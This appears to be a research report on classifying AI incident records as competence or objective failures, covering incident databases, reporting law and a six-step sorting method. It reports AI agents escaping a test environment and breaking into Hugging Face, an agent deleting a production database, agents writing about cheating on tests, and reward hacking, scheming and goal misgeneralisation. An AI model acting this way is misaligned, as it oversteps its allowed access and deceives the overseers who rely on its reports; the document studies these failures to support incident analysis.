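# Competence Failures and Objective Failures in AI Incident Records

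## What do public records of AI incidents contain?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or nearly did. Several organisations keep public databases of these events so that developers and regulators can learn which failures recur. The failures they record vary widely. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the crash among new entries in the AI Incident Database. Four months later, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to take a series of actions with little human direction. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how the agents got out of the test environment and broke into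 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lack of skill explains the robot's crash but not the break-in, which required skill.

The crash is a competence failure because the system could not do what it was meant to do. In the break-in, the system succeeded at something other than what its operators intended, which makes it an objective failure. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Better perception would have prevented the crash into the bus shelter, but a more capable agent might only have broken in faster. We need to know what public incident records contain before we can tell whether they can be sorted by this distinction, how the mix of failures varies across sectors and years, and whether more capable models have changed it.

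### Incidents, near misses and postmortems

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The paper counts both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. In aviation, an "accident" involves death or substantial damage, while an "incident" only raises the risk of an accident, as McGregor (2021) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. McGregor's paper, which introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), uses "incident" for both.

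The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the AIID's current rules. It defines an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. The editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. They exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

An event counts as a near miss (the guide's term is "near harm") only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Errors that stay inside testing or a private draft are also excluded by default. These rules are sensible for a database of harms, but they exclude much of the evidence about objectives,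 because a system that games its score during development and harms nobody produces no incident record.

Harm and near misses are hard to tell apart in practice. According to the AI Incident Database, coders at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified 41 of 100 early entries as harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as unclear or unknown.

A postmortem is an account by a developer, deployer or investigator of what went wrong and why. Its author has usually seen logs that a reporter has not, though that access can be partial. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a report on agents that had attempted exploits on its website during an evaluation run by another firm, Trajectory Labs. According to the excerpt on the AI Incident Database home page, Epoch did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

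### Four public records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AIID. Members of the public and the database's own editors submit published documents, mostly press articles but also court filings, regulators' notices, company disclosures and occasionally social media posts. An editor groups all the documents about one event under a single numbered entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, slightly above the true total because editors retire duplicates.

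An AIID entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the systems involved. An editor may add a note. Entries have no standard field for cause, but outside groups can add their own classifications. One of these, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, codes technical causes and marks each as known or potential. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, it covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database.

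The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AIID's reports but does not collect incidents itself. The company Arcola AI runs the reports through a language model, which has so far classified 1,600 incidents by features including type of risk, severity of harm and the system's purpose. The tracker's "causal" categories cover the responsible entity, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. They do not distinguish systems that failed at their task from systems that pursued the wrong one. The model also suggests possible causes for each incident, based only on the public reports. The reliability of its labels is unsettled. According to one project page, a systematic validation study is not yet complete, while another cites a forthcoming article as finding that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts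 agree with each other.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a far more automated process for its AI Incidents Monitor, now formally the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of 2025. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models select the groups that describe an AI incident or hazard, and another model writes an entry from three of the group's articles. The entry gives a title, a summary, the country, the industry, the type and severity of harm, and the people affected. Again, there is no field for technical cause.

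The monitor held more than 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. Much of the gap comes from differences in method and definition. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is a broader category than a near miss. For example, the monitor has filed an article about the potential misuse of AI for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard, although nothing had yet happened.

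The Loss of Control Observatory covers a much narrower range of incidents. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported that the Observatory draws on posts on X, and that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, manages it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe how they search for posts that contain a screenshot of an exchange with an AI system or a link to one, screen them, and score each for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users do not share) or of related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. After removing duplicates, they count each case that scores at least 5 out of 9 as an incident. They found 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts dated October 2025 to March 2026. At the end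 of August, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reported that the Observatory had counted 1,664 incidents for 2026, including 306 in July.

A transcript is more informative than a news story because it shows what the system did, and sometimes what it wrote about its reasons, rather than only the result. However, the Observatory selects cases that look like objective failures, so its records provide examples of them but can't be used to estimate their share of all incidents.

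The totals of the four records cannot be added or compared. For example, the OECD monitor lists the nearly 700 cases in the Observatory's study as a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Under the AIID's rules, a study that reports only a pattern would be an "issue" and would not count as an incident, unless editors could identify individual events in it.

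### Why the technical cause is usually missing

On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus carrying passengers in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. In a notice that the AI Incident Database attached to its entry, the city said the cause was unknown and under investigation. The bus may not have detected the wall, or it may have detected the wall but its software gave too much weight to keeping clear of the other vehicle. The notice does not contain enough information to distinguish these two failures.

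Most entries are in this position, and many remain in it. News reports appear within days, while an engineering investigation can take a year or more. The AIID's editors can add a later finding to an old entry if someone publishes it and an editor notices. According to the OECD, its system attaches articles for only four days after an event and writes the summary when the entry is first added. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

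Some gaps in incident records are never filled. Paeth and colleagues separate facts that are *unavailable* to an outsider, such as a model's configuration, from facts that are *unattainable* by anyone, because the system's logs were poor or somebody destroyed them. They also describe crashes involving the same vehicle models in which the reports contain no technical detail to distinguish one from another. Two days after the Serve Robotics crash, a delivery robot from another company, Coco, ran into a bus shelter in the same city. In Atherton's list, the title of the Serve Robotics entry mentions undetected glass, but the title of the Coco entry mentions no cause, so assuming the same explanation for both would be a guess.

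Even when an incident's title names a cause, the title is an editor's summary of what the sources claim. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat it as a technical finding about what caused the incident.

### What reaches the press and what does not

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news coverage favours incidents that are novel or emotive, have a human story, or did measurable harm such as a death. Technical mishaps that do no one serious harm tend to go unreported. The AIID's guide describes a further bias towards wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language sources, and away from harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations, and harm done through routine administration.

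That last category matters here because a system that optimises the wrong measure may harm thousands of people a little at a time, without a single visible event such as a crash. One entry in the AIID concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election result. Paeth and colleagues use it as an example of harm to society where it is unclear whether any individual viewer was hurt. Slow objective failures like this are probably under-counted relative to crashes and invented legal citations, though nobody has measured by how much.

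Deliberate misuse, on the other hand, is common in the records. Atherton groups 64 of the 148 entries the AIID added between May and July 2026 under scams and impersonation, political influence operations, or synthetic sexual imagery. In most of these, a person set out to deceive or abuse someone and the software followed that person's instructions, so neither a competence failure nor an objective failure may have occurred.

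Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. The same batch has a cluster of entries from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He cautions against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Calculating a rate would also require data on how much people use each system, which none of the four records contains.

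The largest gap in public records may be incidents inside AI companies. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that in September 2026 volunteer researchers were still finding websites where stray AI agents had gathered. It also described growing concern that the leading developers do not disclose major security incidents. Later that month, Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relayed Axios' report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Not all of those would qualify as incidents, but the number is many times the size of the AIID. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that draws mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

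### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties could fill some of this gap because they fall on the companies that hold the logs, but as of late 2026 those duties are still narrow.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They normally have 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article does not cover near misses. A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if it cannot yet explain the failure. After this first report, it must investigate the incident, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities.

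The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to yet. Separately, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 55 goes further than any of the statutes by calling for a root cause analysis.

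California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but not for the cause. The reporting threshold is also high. Under the law's wording, an intrusion that injures nobody and falls short of catastrophe, like the one at Hugging Face, qualifies only if the model used deceptive techniques to subvert its own developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

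New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows only 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It requires much the same content in reports as California does. Little of this information will reach the public databases soon, because California exempts the reports from its public-records law and its first annual summary, which will anonymise and aggregate the incidents, is not due until 2027.

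## What separates failing at a task from succeeding at the wrong one?

An investigator with a company's complete logs would still need a rule for interpreting them, because a competence failure and an objective failure can produce the same command. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to fix a storage overflow and runs a command that deletes the production database. If the agent was still trying to free up space, it had the right objective but took a step far broader than the job allowed. If it had abandoned the storage problem and was trying to destroy data, its objective had changed.

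In a competence failure, a system is unable to do what people meant it to do, while in an objective failure it succeeds, at least partly, at something else. An incident is a mixed failure if both kinds contributed to it, and undetermined if the record has too little detail to tell them apart. To apply these definitions, an investigator has to know what people wanted from the system, what they told it to do, and what it was actually doing, all of which can differ.

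### Four levels at which things go wrong

Suppose a school wants a tutoring program that helps pupils master a topic. There are four levels to compare:

1. The intended goal is what the people responsible for the system want from it, which here is mastery of the topic.
2. The specified objective is the measure, reward, rule or instruction that they actually give the system. Mastery is hard to measure from minute to minute, so the developer rewards the program for minutes of use. Minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal.
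3. The learned or inferred goal is what the system's behaviour in fact aims at. The program may have learned to keep the lesson window open, because in training an open window always meant more minutes.
4. The action is what the system does, such as the next exercise it shows.

CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes three levels: the task the designer wants, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system does. It helps to split the last level into the objective the system pursues and the result it achieves, because a system can pursue the right objective and still fail.

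Reward hacking starts from a gap between the intended goal and the specified objective. The system scores well on the objective in a way its designers did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who call this specification gaming, compare it to a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe an experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to earn their approval, which was the specified objective, by placing the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

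In goal misgeneralisation, the specified objective can be correct, but the system learns a goal that matches it in training and departs from it elsewhere. The best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a video game in which an agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin. During training the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the same system can then generalise badly from what they specified.

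A misread instruction also produces a wrong goal at the third level, but for a different reason. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) imagines an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant succeeds at buying apples, but it chose them only because it didn't know the employer's preference. Better understanding would have prevented the error, so a misreading like this is normally a competence failure. If the employer had asked for apples by mistake, the assistant would have understood the instruction correctly, and the error would have been in the instruction.

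That leaves slips in execution, where the agent has the right goal but takes the wrong action. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, has a category for errors such as malformed database queries and wrong table names. A separate category covers agents that pursue the wrong objective or fabricate information to finish a task. In one example, GPT-5.4 was told that a database had no column for economic resilience but wrote a query using one anyway. The benchmark does not classify this as a reasoning mistake, because the agent had the correct information. That classification is debatable, since an agent can lose track of information it has read.

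### How researchers arrived at the distinction

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot for an environment free of messes, it might cover the messes up or disable its vision so that it finds none. A second designer might know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every item. A third might specify the objective correctly but train the robot poorly, so that it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to clean.

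A cleaning robot that hides messes is an example of an objective failure, and one that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet is an example of a competence failure. Throwing away a phone could be either, because too little feedback can leave a robot with poor judgement or with the wrong goal.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates the two kinds of failure exactly, using small simulated environments. The agent observes a reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures the behaviour that the designers want. A failure is a specification problem if the reward and the performance function differ, and a robustness problem if they match but the agent still behaves badly. Robustness here means the ability to keep working when conditions or inputs change. This method requires designers to have written down exactly what they want. After a real incident, an investigator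 has to reconstruct that from product descriptions, contracts and testimony.

In 2018, Pedro Ortega and other researchers at DeepMind added a third category, assurance, which concerns whether people can monitor and control a system while it runs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) borrows their distinction between the ideal objective (what the designers want), the design objective (the blueprint) and the revealed objective (the one that best describes the system's behaviour).

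CSET adopted the three DeepMind categories in its *CSETv0* taxonomy, which its coders applied to early incidents in the AI Incident Database. The categories do not correspond neatly to competence and objective failures. The taxonomy defines a specification failure as behaviour that "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". Read literally, this covers almost every accident, since no operator intends a car to fail to detect a pedestrian. Robustness failures are not always competence failures, because Shah, Varma and colleagues classify goal misgeneralisation as a kind of robustness failure. An assurance failure can accompany either of the others, because it concerns why nobody stopped the system, not why it went wrong.

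Christiano defines an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. Alignment in this sense is about motives, so more knowledge or ability would make an assistant better without making it more aligned. He acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system, but he thinks it would be wrong to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people are motivated to maximise it.

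Later work tried to replace motives with something researchers could test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) calls a system misaligned if it can do a task that people want done but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. Shah, Varma and colleagues built on this by provisionally counting a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, makes it perform well. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal. The model need not represent that goal internally or want to pursue it.

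One agent showed both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around obstacles and followed this partner from one penalty to the next. It kept going even though it could observe the penalties, and it scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

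In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call harm misalignment if the system causes it knowingly and against its developer's intent, and a mistake if the system causes it unknowingly. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any cause present in the system or its training. A joke about death that upsets a user is therefore a mistake if nobody told the system that the user was at a funeral. A loan model that rejects minority applicants because of a learned bias is misaligned, even if no part of it could state the bias. Shah and colleagues say that making AI systems more capable is a major way to reduce mistakes, but they do not say this of misalignment. One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart may therefore be to ask whether greater capability would reduce them.

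### Splitting a shortfall into two parts

Let U measure the intended value of an outcome. "Best for U" is the best possible system by that measure, and "best for the specified objective" is a system that maximises perfectly what its designers told it to maximise. The shortfall of a deployed system then splits into two parts:

U(best for U) − U(deployed) = [U(best for U) − U(best for the specified objective)] + [U(best for the specified objective) − U(deployed)]

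The equation is always true, because the middle quantity is subtracted once and added once. The first bracket is the objective part, the value that would be lost even if the system did perfectly what its designers specified. The second bracket is the competence part, the difference that imperfect performance makes.

In an invented example, the tutoring program serves 100 pupils, and U is the number who master the topic. Even the best possible program would reach a U of only 90. A program that perfectly maximised minutes would reach 60, and the deployed program reaches 55. Of the 35-pupil shortfall, 30 come from choosing minutes as the objective and 5 from the program's failure to maximise minutes.

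Now suppose that the deployed program reaches 62 pupils.

| Deployed program | Pupils who master the topic | Shortfall | Objective part | Competence part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 55 | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Second version | 62 | 28 | 30 | −2 |

The competence part is now negative, so the program's weakness protected two pupils. This can happen because a proxy often tracks the intended goal until a system optimises it too strongly. A moderately good program might raise minutes by offering interesting exercises, which also teach. A perfect maximiser would withhold the last hint, because pupils stay longest when they never quite finish. The objective part can't be negative, because no system can score higher on U than the best system for U.

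Ngo and colleagues make the same point about a system that plans ahead, using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. Better predictions usually reduce the system's incompetent errors, but if the scoring is biased, they can make matters worse because the system plans more effectively towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has broken down may do nothing useful.

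Some evidence suggests that capability and keeping to the requested task vary separately in real agents. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents on tasks containing both useful cues and distracting instructions that the user had not requested. GPT-5.5 was the most capable at the tasks but scored comparatively low on keeping to what the user had asked. Claude Opus 4.7's score for keeping to the task was much closer to its capability score. In one example, three agents used the cue, but only Opus 4.7 rejected the distractor. A ranking of these agents by skill would therefore be a poor guide to which ones stayed on task.

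*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the statistical division of errors into bias and variance to AI models. The distinction between competence failures and objective failures is different, because an incompetent system can be wrong in the same way every time.

### A working test

Nobody can calculate U for most real incidents, but an investigator can use the equation as a guide and try to work out whether the harm would have been smaller or larger if the system had been better at what it was set to do.

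If the first version of the tutoring program maximised minutes perfectly, its shortfall would shrink from 35 pupils to 30. The second version's would grow from 28 to 30. The direction of the change gives the sign of the competence part, but not whether that part is larger than the objective part. An investigator who looked only at the direction would call the first version a competence failure, although 30 of its 35 lost pupils would still be lost. The investigator therefore has to ask how much harm would remain. If almost none would, the incident is a competence failure. If the harm would stay the same or grow, it is an objective failure. If the harm would shrink but a substantial part would remain, the incident is mixed.

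"Better" has to mean better at the specified objective. In everyday speech, a better tutoring program is one that teaches more. If we used the word that way here, a better system would have prevented every failure, so every failure would count as incompetence.

Suppose the agent that deleted the database did not realise that the files were in use. A more skilled agent would have checked and deleted something else, so this would be a competence failure. But the agent may have known what the files were and deleted them because that freed the most space. In that case, "free up space" was a poor statement of what the operators wanted, and an agent better at freeing space would have done at least as much damage. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* treats the objective as intact whenever the agent is still working on storage. By that standard, an objective can be intact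 even when the instruction leaves out most of what the operators cared about.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) groups language models' repetition of misinformation from their training data with harms from incompetence. But developers first train these models to predict the next word of a text, which CSET calls a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving sensible responses. A model that predicted better would reproduce a common misconception more faithfully. The test therefore classifies this harm as an objective failure, because it would grow with the model's skill at its training objective.

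Whether a failure looks like one of competence or of objective sometimes depends on how much the system improves. Shah, Varma and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees that grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared almost all the trees, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. With more training, it learned to leave enough trees for the rest to regrow. Because a small improvement made the outcome worse and a large one fixed it, an investigator should specify how much improvement they mean.

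### When the system learns a different goal

The two-part equation gives the wrong answer for goal misgeneralisation. In the coin game, the specified objective was correct, so the objective part is zero and the whole shortfall counts as a competence failure, even though the agent played skilfully.

The same thing could happen to the tutoring program. Suppose the developer rewards it for actual mastery. In the pilot school, every pupil who finished the workbook had mastered the topic, and the program learned to get pupils to the end of the workbook. At a new school, pupils can finish by guessing. A program that pursued workbook completion perfectly would lead 50 pupils there to mastery, and the deployed program leads 48. The best possible result is 90, so the shortfall is 42, and the equation assigns all of it to competence.

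The remedy is to add the learned goal as a step between the specified objective and the deployed system:

U(best for U) − U(deployed) = [U(best for U) − U(best for the specified objective)] + [U(best for the specified objective) − U(best for the learned goal)] + [U(best for the learned goal) − U(deployed)]

The shortfall of 42 becomes 0 + 40 + 2. The objective accounts for the first two terms, and incompetence for only the last 2 pupils. The working test needs the same change, so the investigator asks what would have happened if the system had been better at the goal it was actually pursuing.

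An investigator infers that goal from the system's behaviour, and can do so too easily. For example, a robot stuck in a corner could be described as succeeding at the goal of staying there. To guard against this, Shah, Varma and colleagues require that the system score close to the best possible on a non-trivial task, and that it keep clear abilities when the setting changes.

The same behaviour can be described as failing at a task or as succeeding at the wrong one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites an image classifier that learned to treat tumours as malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture, because rulers and malignant tumours appeared together in its training data.

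The classifier then failed on more varied images. One could describe it as good at spotting rulers or bad at diagnosing cancer, and the test's result depends on the description. Such a case is undetermined without evidence from inside the system or from further experiments.

Other ambiguities matter less for classification. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative when answering harmless questions and did the same with harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured the harmful answer. The fault is in the learned goal under the first explanation and in the specified objective under the second. Both are objective failures, so an investigator can classify the incident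 without deciding between them.

Cases are hardest to classify when the system may not have understood its instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a coding agent that deletes files without permission may be pursuing a conflicting objective, or may have misunderstood or forgotten what the user said. They tell their classifier to assume an ordinary error when the cause is unclear. That rule is cautious for a study of scheming, but a count of both kinds of failure would overstate incompetence unless it left these cases undetermined.

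### Whose goal counts

So far U has stood for what "people" want, but different people want different things. The company that sells the tutoring program may earn money from minutes of use. If U measures what the company wants, none of the shortfall of a program that maximises minutes comes from its objective. The school wants pupils to master the topic, and 30 fewer of them do so with this program. Parents might care more about sleep than about minutes or mastery.

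Researchers judge a system's goals by different standards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues use the developer's intent, and Christiano uses the operator's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects further definitions: Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Leonard Dung compares a model's goals with those its designers want it to have. These definitions can conflict. If a developer builds a system to exploit the public and it does so, its goals are the ones its designers wanted but are undesirable from almost any other human perspective.

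Amodei and colleagues consider outsiders when they discuss side effects, such as a robot rewarded only for moving a box that may knock over a vase on the way. They treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and observe that a side effect everyone likes need not be prevented. If U had to account for those interests too, it would have to combine the interests of everyone the system affects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a long debate over whether a single function can represent even one person's preferences, so a combined U for developers, customers and bystanders is harder still to defend.

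A narrower rule is more practical for incident records. It defines the intended goal as what the people responsible for the system wanted from it, including limits they took for granted, such as not breaking into other companies' computers. If they got what they wanted and others suffered, the incident is neither a competence failure nor an objective failure. It is misuse if someone set out to cause the harm. Otherwise it is an integration harm, which results from using a system in a particular context without any error by the system. This rule keeps the two kinds of failure from covering every complaint about AI, but it also leaves some serious harms outside both.

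Developers and deployers are both responsible, and they may disagree. The AI Incident Database's early taxonomy handled a similar problem by counting harm as "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved roughly as any one of the responsible parties had expected. That rule works for a question about intent, but here it would hide the school's complaint because the company was satisfied. It is better to classify the incident separately for each named party. The tutoring program is then an objective failure for the school but not a failure for the company that sold it.

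## How can one incident be sorted, and how reliable is the result?

An investigator can apply the definitions and the working test to a single incident in six steps:

1. Set aside misuse and attacks. If someone deliberately used the system to cause harm, or tricked it into causing harm, the incident belongs in a category of its own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of incidents involving AI agents, makes a similar cut by separating attacks from safety failures that no adversary triggered.
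2. Name the intended goal and the party that held it. If the developer and the deployer wanted different things, follow the remaining steps separately for each.
3. Name what the system was set to do and, if its behaviour points to a different goal, name that too. If the two match what the responsible party wanted, the incident is an integration harm and needs no further sorting.
4. Apply the working test by estimating how much of the harm would have remained if the system had been better at the goal it was pursuing.
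5. Grade the evidence for that estimate as known (almost certainly right) or potential (probably right).
6. Choose a label from the estimate: competence failure if almost none of the harm would have remained, mixed failure if a substantial part would, and objective failure if all of it or more would. If no answer is even probable, the incident is undetermined.

The grade applies to the whole chain of reasoning. A photograph may prove that a bus hit a wall, but if the investigator thinks the software only probably failed to detect the wall, the label "competence failure" is graded "potential" rather than "known".

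### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

The two grades come from the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor describe in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. They designed it for press reports, which seldom explain how a system worked. An annotator first records the system's goal, which the reports nearly always state, then the methods its developers used, and finally the technical causes of the failure. To fill gaps in the reports, the annotator looks up similar incidents that others have labelled and draws on general knowledge of the technology.

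Each label comes with a supporting passage from a report, the annotator's reasons and a grade. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a technical failure is "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge labelled the first 41 incidents. They graded just over half of their labels as "potential" and found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident.

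GMF does not separate competence failures from objective failures. Its "goal" is a broad task such as translation or content recommendation, so a video recommender gets the same goal whether its developer rewards it for viewing time or for viewers' satisfaction. One of its most common causes, "generalization failure", could describe a system that lost its competence in new conditions or one that stayed competent but pursued the wrong goal. The taxonomy is also of little use when no technical fault occurred. Paeth and colleagues give deepfakes and some harms to society as examples, and such cases are a good reason to set misuse aside before looking for a cause.

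Annotators who look up earlier labels may repeat earlier mistakes. If the first annotators blamed biased data for a translation error, later annotators who consult their work may blame it too. The labels would then be consistent even if the first one was wrong.

### A worked example

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate their method with incident 72 in the AI Incident Database. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software had translated his greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew.

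The GMF annotator takes the goal, translation, directly from the reports. The annotator then searches for incidents with the same goal and finds that Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and that a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Next, the annotator considers what specialists know about translation models, including that they perform poorly on languages with little training data. One report mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, which supports the method labels "neural network" and "distributional learning". Another explains that Arabic has many dialects and that software often mistranslates it. The annotator settles on two technical causes, "distributional bias", which is a skew in the training data, and "limited training data".

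The six-step procedure first checks for misuse. There was none, because nobody used the translator to do harm. Facebook wanted people to understand posts in other languages, and the police wanted to know whether this post was a threat. Both needed an accurate translation, so one analysis covers both.

The software's objective is less certain. Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* quotes a report in the newspaper Haaretz that Facebook used its own proprietary algorithms. Neural translators normally learn to reproduce translations that people have written. If Facebook's did, the incident was a competence failure, because a translator that was better at this would have translated "good morning" correctly and almost none of the harm would have remained.

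One of GMF's two causes supports this answer better than the other. If the system had seen too few examples of the man's dialect, it lacked the knowledge to translate his greeting. But if the examples were skewed and often paired similar Arabic words with violent phrases, a system that imitated them more faithfully might still have written "attack them", and part of the fault would lie in what Facebook had trained it to imitate. Language Log, a blog about linguistics, called the published description of the mistake puzzling.

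The evidence about the arrest is also thin. According to Inquirer's *Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a man on suspicion of incitement and then released him. They would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's account, which is the source for the translation's role. The right label is therefore "competence failure, potential". Haaretz also reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The label omits this, although such an officer would have prevented the arrest as surely as a better translation.

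### Evidence that would decide a case

Better records could have settled most of these doubts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need when an AI agent causes harm. It distinguishes between an agent that performs its task inadequately and one that performs an unintended task, which is close to the distinction between competence and objective failures.

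In the earlier example, an agent deleted a production database while fixing a storage overflow. The prompts would show what its operators asked for and whether they told it to leave live data alone. The activity log would show what the agent could have known. Ignorance is a plausible explanation if no output indicated that the database was in use, and less plausible if a warning appeared just before the deletion, though the agent may have overlooked it. The agent's tool records would show whether a tool had wrongly reported that the files were unused.

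A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task, may contain an explicit statement of the agent's plan. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote about skipping tests in order to cheat. They also warn that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that led to an action, and that developers who penalise a model for writing about reward hacking can teach it to hide what it is doing. Finding a plan to cheat in a trace is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

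Training documents would show whether the developer had rewarded the agent for something like the amount of space it freed. A log of changes to the model would show whether the behaviour began after an update.

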